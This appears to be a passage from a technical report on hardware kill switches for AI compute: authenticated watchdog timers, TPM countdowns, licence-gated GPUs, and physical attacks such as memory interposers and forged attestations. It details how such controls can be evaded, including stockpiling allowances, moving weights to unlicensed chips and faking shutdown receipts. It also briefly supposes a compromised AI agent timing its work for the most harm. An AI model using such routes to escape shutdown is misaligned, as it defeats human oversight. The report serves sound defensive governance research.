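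The external timer shared only two data wires and a reset wire with the main board. It ran a 200-line control program and 3,600 lines of cryptographic code that its developers had mathematically verified. That is far less code than a management controller needs, and an attacker on the main board can reach the timer only through the simple ticket interface. However, someone with physical access could cut the reset wire.

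The researchers measured how much CIDER slowed the boards when they fetched a renewal ticket every minute, and how long each board took to start.

| | HummingBoard Edge | Compute Module 3 | Nucleo-L476RG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown with one-minute tickets | 0.28% | 0.32% | 0.64% |
| Start without CIDER | 0.98 s | 1.25 s | 0.01 s |
| Start with a boot ticket | 1.25 s | 1.73 s | 4.35 s |
| Start without a boot ticket | 6.42 s | 8.61 s | 17.50 s |
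| Start with a small firmware update | 15.60 s | 20.80 s | 30.20 s |

The slowdowns are small enough to ignore. On the two more powerful boards, the variation between test programs was larger than the average slowdown. Starting without a boot ticket took longer because the board had to contact the authority and reset again. On the cheapest board, even a start with a ticket took more than four seconds, mostly because its slow processor had to do the cryptography. A few extra seconds would hardly matter on a data-centre server, which often takes minutes to start.

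The boards also ran standard operating systems and applications normally, with tickets every 15 seconds in short tests and every four hours in day-long ones. These tests show that CIDER adds little overhead and works with ordinary software, but they are weaker evidence that it resists attack, because the test software was cooperative.

Building the latches revealed a problem on each board. The HummingBoard let software reset its storage chip without resetting the processor, so malicious code could have reopened the write latch and then changed the protected startup code. The researchers prevented this with a storage feature that required a secret number to remove the protection. On the Compute Module, the storage chip's reset pin was not connected to any reset signal, so the latch would have stayed locked even after a restart. The researchers soldered on a wire to connect the pin.

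The components on both boards were suitable, but the connections between them were not. A server has many more chips that can reset separately, so its designer would need to check each one, including any that store startup code.

### A timer inside the TPM

An authenticated timer could also go inside the TPM, which many computers already have. Microsoft applied for a patent on this in March 2019 and received it in April 2022 (Thom, Telfer and colleagues, 2022, *Cryptographic hardware watchdog*). Several of CIDER's designers are among the inventors.

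In the patent, the TPM counts down while it waits for the answer to a cryptographic challenge. The computer must request the answer from a remote service. If the TPM receives the correct answer in time, it restarts the countdown and later creates a new challenge. Otherwise it resets the computer, which then starts from read-only memory.

An ordinary TPM waits for commands, so compromised software can keep it idle by sending nothing. With the timer, sending nothing leads to a reset.

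Thom and colleagues describe two ways to build such a timer. A manufacturer could put both the timer and the cryptographic check in the TPM's circuits, or the TPM's firmware could do the check and control a simpler timer in the circuits. The firmware version would be easier to deploy because an update could add it to existing TPMs that have the simpler timer, but a flaw in the firmware could let an attacker restart the timer without a signed message.

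In one version of the patent's design, the challenge is a hash puzzle that the remote service can answer because it has more computing power or already knows the solution. That might be adequate for an electricity meter, but an attacker in an AI data centre could have as much computing power as the service. A signature on a fresh nonce, which the patent also describes, is safer.

The service can refuse to answer if it finds signs of malware or if the computer has failed to install an update, restart or respond to requests. It can also send a ticket that reboots the computer immediately, without waiting for the timer. Compromised software would discard this ticket, so the timer still determines the longest delay before a reboot.

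A patent doesn't show that anyone has built the invention, but similar features have entered industry standards. Embedded Computing Design's *Defeating the Rise of Cyber Threats with Latest TPM 2.0 Specification* lists an Authenticated Countdown Timer among the new features of the TPM standard. According to the programming reference *Class TPM2_ACT_SetTimeout_REQUEST*, one command sets the number of seconds before that timer expires. Each command replaces the remaining time rather than adding to it, so repeating the command doesn't build up days of permission.

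The command to change the timer requires authorisation. A kill switch could use a policy like the one that protects server 12's disk key, so that software could change the timer only with a fresh signature from the authority. The motherboard would also have to reset the whole machine when the timer expired.

The Trusted Computing Group's *Cyber Resilient Module and Building Block Requirements* (2022) covers watchdogs and latches more generally. In this approach, an authority outside the device manages the watchdog, according to the group's *Ensuring cyber resilience from the hardware up*. Manufacturers may not have adopted the standard, so a server buyer would still have to ask whether a particular machine includes these features.

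### Lazarus builds the timer in software

Even a $3 timer is a large expense for the cheapest devices, and the extra microcontroller may be as complex as the device it protects. Huber and colleagues therefore built Lazarus, a successor to CIDER that needs no extra chip. It runs the authenticated timer in TrustZone, a protected mode of ARM processors with memory and devices that ordinary software cannot access.

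The protected code uses the processor's ordinary watchdog. That watchdog can count for only a few minutes, so Lazarus combines many short periods into a long one. If the hardware watchdog runs for one minute and the authority grants ten, Lazarus sets a counter to 10. Just before each minute ends, the watchdog interrupts the processor, and the protected code lowers the counter and restarts the watchdog. When the permission runs out, the code stops restarting the watchdog and the device resets.

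A valid ticket sets this counter instead of adding to it. Three ten-minute tickets submitted together give only ten minutes, which avoids the accumulation that CIDER allows. An attacker might still save an unused ticket and submit it just before the timer runs out, unless the nonce has expired by then.

Huber and colleagues also found that an attacker could stop the watchdog timer on their test processor by putting the device into one of its deepest sleep modes, which stop the clock that drives the timer. Lazarus blocks those modes, mainly because a device might never wake up to receive a repair.

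A watchdog timer that stops counting while the machine sleeps can let a server run past its deadline. For example, a server could go to sleep with 23 hours left on its timer, wake up a month later and run for another 23 hours. The authority would have assumed that the server stopped a day after its last signed ticket. To enforce a deadline, the timer must keep counting during sleep or reset the machine when it wakes.

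Lazarus slowed its test device by 0.8 percent with one-minute tickets and by 0.001 percent with daily ones. Each renewal required only 288 bytes of message data. The main drawback of omitting the extra chip is that the timer shares a processor with the attacker's software, so a flaw in TrustZone or in the protected code could disable the timer. Attacks that only read TrustZone's memory are less serious, because the timer still holds no secrets.

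A later design shows how quickly the amount of trusted code can grow. *Advanced System Resiliency Based on Virtualization Techniques for IoT Devices* (Röckl, Protsenko and colleagues, 2021) extends dominance to machines shared by several organisations. Each organisation can reset and replace its own virtual machine, a separate software environment on the shared hardware, without interrupting the others. The owner of the hardware can still reset everything.

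This would be useful in a data centre, where the authority may want to stop one customer's AI model but not another customer's database. It also improves on attestation at startup, because requests for tickets include information about the virtual machine's current state. But an organisation's control over its virtual machine depends on the hardware owner's cooperation. The prototype has about 600,000 lines of trusted code, not counting the program that runs the virtual machines. Röckl and colleagues acknowledge that remote recovery is impossible if an attacker compromises the trusted code. For a kill switch, a small external timer that stops the whole machine is a useful backup to a system this large.

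### The case against unconditional recovery

CIDER's designers promised that the authority could recover a device "unconditionally", and Lazarus's designers made a similar promise. Al Atiiq and Gehrmann challenged both promises in *Regaining Dominance in CIDER and Lazarus* (2024). They tested their attacks on Lazarus, whose code was publicly available. Al Atiiq's *Principles and solutions for improved availability and code vulnerability detection* (2025) reprints the paper in full.

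For the first attack, the researchers placed a router they controlled between the device and the authority. They let the device start normally and then changed one bit in each message. The signatures no longer matched, so the authority rejected the device's requests and issued no tickets. The device ran for 59.83 seconds and reset. After that, its demonstration program waited for a reply from the authority until the default one-hour timer reset the device again. This cycle continued as long as the router altered the messages.

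The second attack used a known flaw in FreeRTOS, the small operating system on the device. Al Atiiq and Gehrmann asked the system to reserve a gigabyte of memory for network messages, far more than the device had. The network connection failed to start, so the device could not get tickets and kept resetting. Resetting did not fix the problem if the bad setting survived the reset.

These attacks show that a device can remain out of service even though its timer works correctly. They are weaker evidence that the original designs failed to meet their guarantees. Both teams had assumed that nobody could block the network forever, and altering every message has the same effect as blocking the network. For the second attack, Al Atiiq and Gehrmann had to modify Lazarus so that the size of the message queue could change. They reasonably reply that a critical device such as a pacemaker could not wait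 up to 48 hours for somebody to repair the network.

In both attacks, the timer still expired and the device was reset by its deadline. The critique therefore refutes the claim that a device will always recover, but not the claim that the timer can force it to stop. A traffic light operator needs the device to recover as well as stop, while an authority that wants to shut down a dangerous server mainly needs it to stop.

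### Minimal operation without a ticket

Al Atiiq and Gehrmann redesigned Lazarus to keep devices useful during such attacks. If the normal program cannot get a ticket, the device resets into a separate checking program, which tries again. If the checking program gets a ticket, the fault was probably in the normal program, and the authority can order an update. If it also fails, the device treats the failure as a network fault and switches to a minimal program that does not need tickets. On their test device, this program kept reading a sensor and saving the measurements.

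The minimal program occasionally checks whether the network has recovered. The device returns to normal operation only after the authority confirms that the connection works. It waits longer before each new attempt to return, so that an attacker who interferes intermittently cannot keep switching it back and forth.

The redesign raised availability during the network attack from 1.66 percent to 99.95 percent. In the one-hour test, the original device worked for 59.83 seconds and the new one for 3,598.31 seconds, losing less than two seconds to switching programs. These figures count minimal operation as full uptime. They also depend on the length of the test. Over two hours, the original device's availability would have been 0.83 percent.

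For a shutdown, the same result looks much worse. The new device had a valid ticket for only about the first minute, so it ran without the authority's permission for roughly 98 percent of the hour. Al Atiiq and Gehrmann call their approach "best effort dominance", meaning that the authority can control the device while messages get through but can no longer guarantee a stop within a fixed time.

A server without a ticket cannot tell whether the authority refused to sign one or an attacker blocked it. The authority could send a signed refusal, but an attacker who controls the network path could discard that too. An attacker can therefore trigger whatever the server does when it receives nothing, simply by blocking its messages. For example, if the server switches to minimal operation when no ticket arrives, an attacker can keep it there indefinitely by blocking the network.

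That is still better than letting the compromised software continue, because the reset replaces it with the minimal program. The danger depends on what that program can do and how well the hardware protects it. If an attacker can exploit a flaw in it, they get a machine with no time limit. In the prototype, the protected memory was too small for the checking program, so the researchers put it in ordinary memory. They say a real product would have to protect the program.

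Al Atiiq and Gehrmann also propose removing boot tickets, partly because they can make the authority wait for two resets before a new attestation. For server 12, this could cut the longest delay from 48 hours to 24, but only if the server started in the checking program after the first reset, rather than in the normal software with a fresh timer.

When its last ticket expires, an AI server could enter a minimal mode that does not defeat the shutdown. It could save its logs and report its state while its GPUs have no power and the disk that holds the AI model stays locked. The timer could keep running and turn the whole server off after another hour. A hospital server might need much longer, but its minimal program could provide patient records without running any AI model. In both cases, hardware has to enforce these limits. If the minimal program could turn the GPUs back on, an attacker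 could use it to do so without a ticket.

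## AI chips that stop when their licence runs out

A watchdog timer stops a server by resetting it from outside the processor. Designers could also build the same rule into AI accelerators (the GPUs and similar chips that train and run AI models), so that a chip computes only while it has a valid licence. The licence is a renewal ticket that, in most proposals, permits an amount of work rather than a length of time.

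One reason to put the licence check inside the chip is that people steal, resell and smuggle chips. An authority can run a separate wire to a server in its own data centre, but not to a chip in an unknown building, where the owner can block any order to stop. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) concludes that an expiring licence is the only reliable way to build a remote off-switch.

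The US think tank CNAS (2024) proposed "operating licenses" for AI chips and noted that similar licences were already in commercial use. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, mentions Intel On Demand, which unlocks extra processor features for customers. A licence that works as a kill switch controls the whole chip, so it has to withstand much more determined attackers.

### A licence check in firmware

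The quickest way to add licences would be a firmware update. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a minimal version called offline licensing. The chip needs no network connection, because its owner can request licences by any means, including email.

Each licence is a small signed file with the chip's identity, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles. On a chip that runs at 1.5 GHz, it would last

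10¹⁵ ÷ (1.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 667,000 seconds,

or just under eight days. The firmware enforces the limit in four steps.

1. When the chip starts or its allowance runs out, the firmware looks for a stored licence.
2. It checks the authority's signature, the chip's identity and that the licence number is higher than any the chip has used.
3. It records the licence number and adds the cycles to a meter.
4. The meter falls as the chip runs. At zero, the chip halts and the firmware returns to step 1.

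A chip that stops when its licence runs out needs three features. Secure boot rejects altered firmware, and rollback protection rejects older versions that lack the licence check. The third is permanent memory that records which licences the chip has used and that an attacker cannot rewrite.

NVIDIA's product brief for the H100, a data-centre GPU, describes secure boot and rollback protection. Rollback protection has to store the lowest permitted version, so Petrie infers that the H100 has secure permanent memory. It is unclear how much of that memory is free. If it consists of fuses that the chip can set only once, there may be only tens or hundreds of unused bits.

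If a chip used one spare bit for each licence, having fewer bits would slow down a shutdown because each licence would have to last longer. To cover five years, each licence would have to last about 18 days with 100 bits, or two months with 30. Alternatively, the chip could request a licence for a fresh nonce at every start. It would then need no record of old licences, but it could not start without a reply from the authority.

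Owners could also stockpile licences. To prevent this, Petrie suggests that the authority send more licences only after it receives an attestation that the chip has used its earlier ones.

The H100 has useful parts for such a system but not the system itself. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) notes that the chip has no built-in sealed logging or hardware-level oversight. NVIDIA would have to write and sign the licensing firmware. Working only from public documents, Petrie roughly estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six.

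The design's main weakness is that one check protects the whole chip. An attacker with physical access can replace the firmware and disturb the chip's voltage just as it checks the firmware's signature. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) explain that a chip without protection against this may accept the attacker's firmware. Repeating the attack on thousands of chips would be difficult, which gives some protection against smugglers.

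An attacker who controls only the software on server 12 would look for a bug in the signed firmware that lets them refill the meter. After an update fixes the bug, the chip must raise its minimum permitted version, or the attacker can reinstall the flawed firmware, as Shen and Qin did on AMD's Milan processor.

### Thousands of separate locks

Petrie's 2025 design for embedded off-switches removes this single point of failure by spreading thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each chip. Each block controls a piece of logic that the chip needs and requires its own permission.

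1. The block generates a random 128-bit nonce.
2. The chip sends the nonce to the authority, probably through the chip's owner.
3. If the authority approves, it signs a licence for that nonce.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key built permanently into its circuit.
5. If the signature is valid, the block adds the permitted amount to its usage allowance.
6. The allowance falls by one with each operation. At zero, the block halts the logic it controls.

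The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, so the chip cannot do useful work after a restart until it gets a new licence. As with CIDER's timer, untrusted software can carry the nonces and licences, and the block contains no secret to steal.

The logic under a block's control can be very simple. Petrie's example is a switch that sends data left if the data's address begins with 0 and right if it begins with 1. But the blocks have to cover every useful route through the chip. If they leave one open, an attacker can rewrite a program to use only that route. Petrie therefore recommends checking the chip's layout to make sure several blocks control each route.

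The blocks take up little space. A compact circuit for checking signatures has fewer than 9,000 gates, or about 36,000 transistors at four per gate. The random number generator may need only about 70 more. Petrie rounds the total to 40,000 transistors a block, so for 10,000 blocks on a chip the size of an H100,

10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors
400 million ÷ 80 billion = 0.5 percent of the chip.

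This excludes the circuits that carry nonces and licences to and from the blocks. Petrie also warns that fitting thousands of blocks around the existing logic could complicate the chip's physical design.

The number of signatures may be a bigger problem than the number of transistors. Suppose a million chips with 10,000 blocks each renew their licences twice a day. The authority would have to sign 20 billion licences a day, or about 230,000 a second. It could instead sign one hash per chip, covering all of that chip's nonces, which would reduce the load to about 23 a second. Each block would then need extra circuitry to check that its own nonce was included.

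Each renewal also sends data out of the data centre. Petrie estimates about 10 kilobytes per chip, which is consistent with a chip that has around 1,000 blocks. With 10,000 blocks, the nonces alone would take up 160 kilobytes. That is very little data for a normal network, but operators who keep a data centre disconnected for security may object to sending any.

### The chance of a repeated nonce

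An attacker could reuse an old licence if a block happened to generate the same nonce again. In a footnote, Petrie estimates how many licences the authority might issue over five years:

10³ blocks per chip × 10⁶ chips × 2 licences a day × 5 years × 365 days = 3.65 × 10¹².

That is 3.65 trillion, but the paper gives 36 trillion, which would be about right for 10,000 blocks per chip instead of 1,000.

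Having 36 trillion earlier nonces rather than 3.65 trillion makes no practical difference. There are 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible nonces, so the chance that a new one matches an earlier one is about 10⁻²⁶ with 3.65 trillion earlier nonces and about 10⁻²⁵ with 36 trillion. Even with 36 trillion, a chip whose 10,000 blocks each tried a million nonces a second would take about 30 million years, on average, to find a match.

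These figures hold only if the nonces are truly random. An attacker who could push the generator towards a few values would find a match much sooner. Petrie suggests combining several sources of randomness in each block. Some blocks could also avoid random numbers by combining a unique block number with a permanent count of the licences they have used. About 2,000 one-time memory bits would be enough for daily licences over five years.

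### Why more blocks help the defender

An attacker has to bypass thousands of security blocks, whereas in computer security finding one way in is usually enough. Bypassing one block frees only one small piece of logic, and the chip still fails when the others halt.

Petrie expects that an attacker would have to disable most of a chip's 10,000 blocks. If an attacker with laboratory equipment can disable each block without damaging the chip 99.9 percent of the time, the chance of disabling 5,000 blocks without damage is about 0.7 percent, and the chance of disabling all 10,000 is about 0.005 percent. Such an attacker would therefore ruin nearly every chip they tried to unlock.

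This advantage disappears if a bug in the common circuit design or a stolen signing key opens all the blocks at once. To reduce the risk of a shared bug, Petrie proposes mixing several kinds of block in each chip. The blocks could use different signature schemes, including some that resist quantum computers, and a few could use no cryptography.

In the version without cryptography, each block shares 10,000 secret bits with the authority. The nonce selects 50 of them, and a valid licence must contain those 50. An attacker who recorded about 100 licences could know half the secret, so a new nonce would select, on average, 25 bits the attacker didn't know. Petrie calculates that guessing them would take about 2²⁵ attempts, or a year at one attempt a second.

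But an attacker who can restart the chip to get new nonces can keep doing so until an easy one appears. About one nonce in 2,100 leaves 13 or fewer unknown bits, which take at most 8,192 guesses. At one second for each nonce and each guess, the attack would take about two hours on average. If the block changed its nonce after every wrong guess, the attack would take about three weeks.

Adding more blocks also creates more ways for a healthy chip to fail. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of failing in a given year, about 1 percent of chips with 10,000 blocks would have a block fail that year. Petrie expects manufacturers to manage this with the methods they already use for other parts of a chip.

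### An allowance of work has no deadline

An allowance of operations limits how much work a chip can do after the authority stops signing, but not when it does that work. Suppose a GPU in server 12 has enough allowance for one day at full speed when the authority discovers an attack. If the attacker runs the GPU continuously at full speed, it stops after a day. At a tenth of that speed, it runs for ten days. If the attacker leaves it switched on but idle for six months, it can still do a full day's work afterwards.

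If a licence allows a fixed amount of computation, the time left before the chip stops is the remaining allowance divided by the rate of use, and the attacker controls that rate. Such a limit may be enough to prevent a large training run, which needs a certain amount of computation whenever it happens. It is less useful against a compromised AI agent, because the attacker could save the allowance for when it would do the most harm.

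Petrie and Aarne recognise that owners could save up usage time in this way and suggest requiring usage reports. A timer would be more reliable. In the security-block design, losing power already resets the allowance to zero, so the timer would need to run only while the chip has power. The block could stop when either the time or the allowance ran out.

The authority still cannot end a licence early, so setting a licence's length involves the same trade-off as setting a watchdog timer. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, which would give owners time to restore a broken connection. Owners could also send nonces and receive licences by satellite or on a hand-carried storage device.

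Some designs slow the chip instead of stopping it. Ansari describes a proposal from RAND, a US research organisation, in which a GPU falls to 1 percent of its normal performance when its licence expires. This lets the owner keep running small tasks, but 10,000 such GPUs could still do as much work as 100 normal ones.

### A processor that enforces agreed rules

A security block checks only whether the chip has permission to run. Petrie and colleagues also propose flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, which could control what a chip does once it has permission. A small guarantee processor monitors the AI chip and enforces rules set by the chip's owner, a regulator or a group of governments. A secure enclosure surrounds both chips and is designed to erase their secret keys if someone tries to open it.

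In the strongest version, all data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through a component called an interlock, which the guarantee processor controls. The rules could require a licence for any use of the chip, which would make the system a remote off-switch, or they could require one only for very large training runs.

A limit on training has to cover all the chips working together. Petrie and Aarne propose that each guarantee processor keep a log of the operations each chip has contributed and send it with the data. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip added its own work to one running total, chip A would count its first 2,000 operations twice and reach 5,000. Keeping a separate entry for each chip gives the correct total of 3,000.

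A developer could still try to hide earlier work by saving the results and loading them later as if they were new data. The guarantee processor could therefore require an auditor to approve large amounts of incoming data, or delay that data for months. These rules are much harder to write correctly than a rule that stops every chip without a licence.

The rules may need to change, so flexHEG allows updates, but only if enough of the agreed parties sign them. Each licence can specify the oldest firmware version that may use it, which stops an owner from avoiding a stricter rule indefinitely by not installing the update. If licences last three months, an owner can avoid a new rule for up to three months.

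Ansari points out that one guarantee processor is easier to enclose than thousands of blocks but is also a single point of failure. Petrie and Aarne suggest using three processors from different manufacturers and following the majority. This would help if one of them had a fault or a hidden backdoor, but not if all three ran the same flawed program. A processor that can interpret complex rules also needs a much larger program than a circuit that checks a signature.

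Checking all the chip's data could also slow the chip down, and Ansari considers the size of the slowdown an open question. For encryption alone, Petrie and Aarne estimate that an H100 would use about 3 percent of its computing power to encrypt traffic on its fast links to other GPUs, and about 11 percent to encrypt all traffic to its memory. Dedicated circuits could reduce this load, and putting the memory inside the enclosure would make encrypting memory traffic less necessary.

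### What engineers have built

In *WADJET*, El-Hadedy (2026) built and tested a related system for a small accelerator. The system places a gate between a processor and the accelerator on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be configured after manufacture. The gate lets the accelerator start a job only if a separate authority has approved that exact job.

A job in this system is one matrix multiplication, which the processor normally starts with 12 separate instructions. The authority encrypts the 12 instructions and a sequence number as one message and adds an authentication code. The gate checks the complete message, confirms that the number is higher than the last one, and only then passes the instructions to the accelerator. If software changes or repeats a job, none of its instructions reach the accelerator.

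In tests with a small chip running a language model, the gate released all 21,000 approved jobs and none of the 14,700 altered or repeated ones. El-Hadedy also proved mathematically that the part of the circuit that releases jobs works correctly for every possible input. This is good evidence that fixed hardware can withhold work from an accelerator even when the software is hostile.

El-Hadedy designed the gate to block unapproved jobs, but it could also act as an off-switch if the authority stopped approving jobs. Approvals do not expire, however, so software could save a series of approved jobs and run them later in order. Approving each job separately would also be a heavy burden at scale. One pass through the test model requires 210 jobs, and the gate adds about 10 microseconds to each, or about 2.1 milliseconds per pass. A data-centre GPU runs far larger models, so it would probably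 need one approval for a whole batch of work.

No comparable public test exists for a licence system on a data-centre GPU. The table summarises the evidence for each design.

| Design | What checks permission | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Offline licensing | Signed firmware on the existing chip | Written design |
| Security blocks | Thousands of circuits in the chip | Written design with size estimates |
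| FlexHEG | A guarantee processor in an enclosure | Written designs and a prototype that measures power use |
| WADJET | A fixed circuit in front of the accelerator | Working hardware on a small FPGA chip |

In April 2026, Ansari rated hardware off-switches as needing research and development, a category for plausible ideas without working prototypes. The flexHEG prototype uses power measurements to monitor a chip, which is much easier than controlling one. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists protection against physical tampering among the open problems.

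IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* proposes a three-year, roughly $30 million programme to produce a mature flexHEG prototype, which companies would then have to turn into a product. The time is a larger obstacle than the money, because $30 million is a small sum for the AI industry.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding flexHEG to all leading chip designs would take one to four years. The new chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to make older ones uncompetitive for developing the most advanced models. If manufacturers started at the end of 2026, they would finish the change between 2030 and 2034. They may not start. NVIDIA publicly opposes kill switches in its chips, and according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a US chip security bill explicitly does not require them.

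### Chips and copies outside the mechanism

Even a perfect off-switch stops only the chips that contain it. Suppose an AI model runs as 1,250 copies on 10,000 GPUs, with eight GPUs per copy. If 9,500 of the GPUs need licences and the authority stops signing new ones, the other 500 can still run 62 copies at full speed. An attacker who knows which GPUs are exempt can move the most important work there before the licences expire.

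A training run that uses all 10,000 GPUs is easier to disrupt, because it stops when most of them halt. But if someone has saved the partly trained model, they can continue more slowly on the remaining 500. The GPUs don't have to be in the same building. Ansari reports that companies have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections.

The number of existing chips is the main obstacle to complete coverage. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China and about 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. A survey of large data centres matched only 15 percent of the chips to specific buildings.

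*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that existing chips will stay in use for a long time, even if every new one has to include governance features. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of NVIDIA's chips doubles every ten months. If that continued and all new chips needed licences, the unlicensed share of computing power would fall to a quarter after 20 months and about 6 percent after 40. But the old chips would still have enough power to run models people had already built.

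Firmware updates could add licences to some existing chips, but an owner who wants to avoid control has no reason to install them. The authority could offer incentives, such as continued warranty cover or access to new chips. These would work best on large companies that need regular supplies, and least on owners who are already hiding their chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips will become impractical before tracking new ones or controlling known ones does. Satellites can reliably detect data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. As developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, smaller hidden data centres matter more.

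If the authority knows where a data centre is and can enter it, it can cut the power to every chip there, whether or not the chips need licences. A licence requirement is most useful when someone moves a chip to a place the authority cannot reach, because the chip still stops when its licence runs out. Neither method works on an older chip that doesn't need a licence and is in an unknown building.

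Copying a model is much easier than moving chips. A model's weights, the numbers it learns during training, are ordinary files. If an attacker copies them from server 12 to a machine whose chips don't need a licence, the model can run there even after every GPU in server 12 has stopped.

FlexHEG could make copying harder by encrypting the weights before they leave the enclosure, so that only approved flexHEG devices can decrypt them. This would protect a model trained and kept entirely on such devices, but not one whose developers had published the weights or whose weights were stolen before the encryption began.

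## Physical attacks on the hardware root of trust

Someone who can open server 12's case can attack components that its software cannot reach. If a component signs receipts, an attacker may be able to steal its key and report shutdowns that never happened. If a component records used licences, they may be able to restore an old record and use a licence twice. If they can disconnect the circuit that stops the processor, they can keep it running without a key or a licence.

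### Which components have a secret to steal

A component that only checks signatures, such as CIDER's timer or one of Petrie's signature-checking blocks, holds no secret, but one that signs receipts needs a private key, which a thief can copy.

| Component | Secret inside | What a thief could do with the secret | An attack that needs no secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticated watchdog timer | None | Nothing | Disconnect the reset wire |
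| Security block that checks signatures | None | Nothing | Bypass most of the blocks on the chip |
| Forzani's trigger circuit | Key shared with the monitor | Create triggers, perhaps including one that undoes a shutdown | Disconnect the circuit from the memory bus |
| TPM that signs receipts | Private attestation key | Sign false receipts | Reset the TPM but not the processor |
| TPM that releases a disk key | Disk key | Start the server without permission | Read the disk key on its way to the processor |

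Stealing a key matters more than cutting reset wires because a thief may need only one visit to produce any number of false receipts, while someone cutting wires has to visit every machine.

### Attestation keys read from memory

Many server processors can run a program, or a whole virtual machine, in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a region that the operating system cannot read. The processor encrypts the region's memory and signs attestations about the code inside it. Intel's versions are SGX and TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. A kill switch could run its shutdown receiver in a TEE and sign receipts there.

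In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on TEEs. Each uses an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a memory module and the rest of the computer. The attacks exploit the fact that the encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same encrypted value. Someone watching the memory traffic can recognise repeated values and work out what they stand for. Intel's earlier encryption for PCs did not have this weakness, but it covered only 512 megabytes of memory, and Intel wanted to protect up to a terabyte on servers.

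| Attack | Access needed | Cost and time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Physical access to a server with DDR4 memory | Second-hand electronics, 45 minutes | Intel SGX attestation key |
| Battering RAM | Brief access to the motherboard of a server with DDR4 memory | Less than €50 for the interposer | Access to protected memory on Intel and AMD servers |
| TEE.fail | Physical access to a server with newer DDR5 memory, and control of its operating system | Less than $1,000, 3 to 15 minutes | Intel attestation key, and program keys on AMD |

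The time for WireTap comes from SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. For TEE.fail, Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) gives three minutes, while *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* gives 15. Either would fit into a routine maintenance visit.

WireTap used a stolen key to attack Crust, a network that pays people to store files on their computers and relies on the computers' attestations as proof. According to SecurityWeek, WireTap showed that an attacker could fake those proofs. With such a key, an operator could similarly sign a statement that server 12 had stopped its AI model while the model was still running.

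Chuang, Seto and colleagues, in *TEE.fail*, extracted an Intel key from a machine that Intel rated as fully up to date. With that key, they could sign any report and run the supposedly protected program on any processor. Earlier work had put the cost of equipment for watching memory traffic at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs for less than $1,000 with tweezers, a soldering iron and an outdated signal analyser.

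These attacks read the server's main memory, so they do not reach a key that a separate TPM keeps on its own chip. On AMD processors, Chuang and colleagues extracted a signing key from a program in a protected virtual machine, but not the processor's attestation key. If the shutdown receiver were such a program and signed its own receipts, stealing its key could be enough to forge them.

### A borrowed GPU attestation

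Chuang and colleagues also passed NVIDIA's attestation checks for confidential computing while running an AI service with no protection. They requested a genuine attestation from a GPU in another computer and presented it as their own, along with a forged Intel report covering the rest of the machine. They didn't need to steal the private key inside an NVIDIA chip.

A regulator could be misled in the same way about a shutdown. Suppose it asks for proof that the GPUs in server 12 have loaded a restricted configuration. The operator could send genuine statements from eight spare GPUs that had loaded it, while the GPUs in server 12 continued as before. The signatures and nonces would all be valid. To catch this, the regulator needs a record of which GPUs belong in server 12, made before anyone had a reason to falsify it.

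### The manufacturers' response

Intel and AMD both said their protections did not cover these attacks. Intel (2025) said it did not plan to assign WireTap or Battering RAM a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, because its memory encryption was never meant to stop someone with physical access from altering or replaying data. For newer Xeon processors, it recommended an extra integrity check that can help against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeated that position for the later attack of the same name. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) said the company planned no mitigations.

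The companies' position is consistent with what they had promised, but it leaves a gap in the protection of a kill switch. A customer who rents a server from a large cloud provider can reasonably rely on the provider to keep intruders away from the memory, but a regulator who wants to constrain the provider can't, because the provider has physical access to the hardware. Intel told the researchers that no microcode update could change the encryption, so servers already in use will keep this weakness.

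### Receipts that are false without a stolen key

An attacker can also get a false receipt from a TPM even if its key is safe. Server 12's reset count and TPM clock are evidence about the processor only if the TPM and processor share a reset signal and a power supply. If the TPM is a separate chip, an attacker who can reach its wires can reset it alone and cut its power overnight while the processor keeps running until morning. The TPM will then report the same figures as if the whole server had been off.

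Faults can also make hardware sign false data. In *Hello Again*, Werling, Prein and colleagues (2026) briefly disturbed the supply voltage of a GigaDevice flash memory chip while it was reporting the value of a security counter. About one attempt in ten made the chip report a wrong number with a valid authentication code. The researchers considered this a minor flaw because they could not choose the number. For a receipt, even a random error could help an attacker who can try repeatedly and send only the result they want. The authority can prevent this by accepting only one answer to each nonce and treating a missing answer as a failure.

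### Keys on the wire between the TPM and the processor

A person with physical access can also obtain permission to run. Server 12's TPM releases the disk key only with the authority's signature. But if the TPM is a separate chip, the key travels to the processor along wires on the motherboard. Werling and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers read disk keys from such wires. Someone who records the key during one approved start can decrypt the disk from then on without another signature.

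TPM commands can encrypt such values in transit, but only if the server's software requests it. A firmware TPM runs inside the processor chip, so it avoids the exposed wires. However, it has little permanent memory of its own, which creates a different weakness.

### Counters that go backwards

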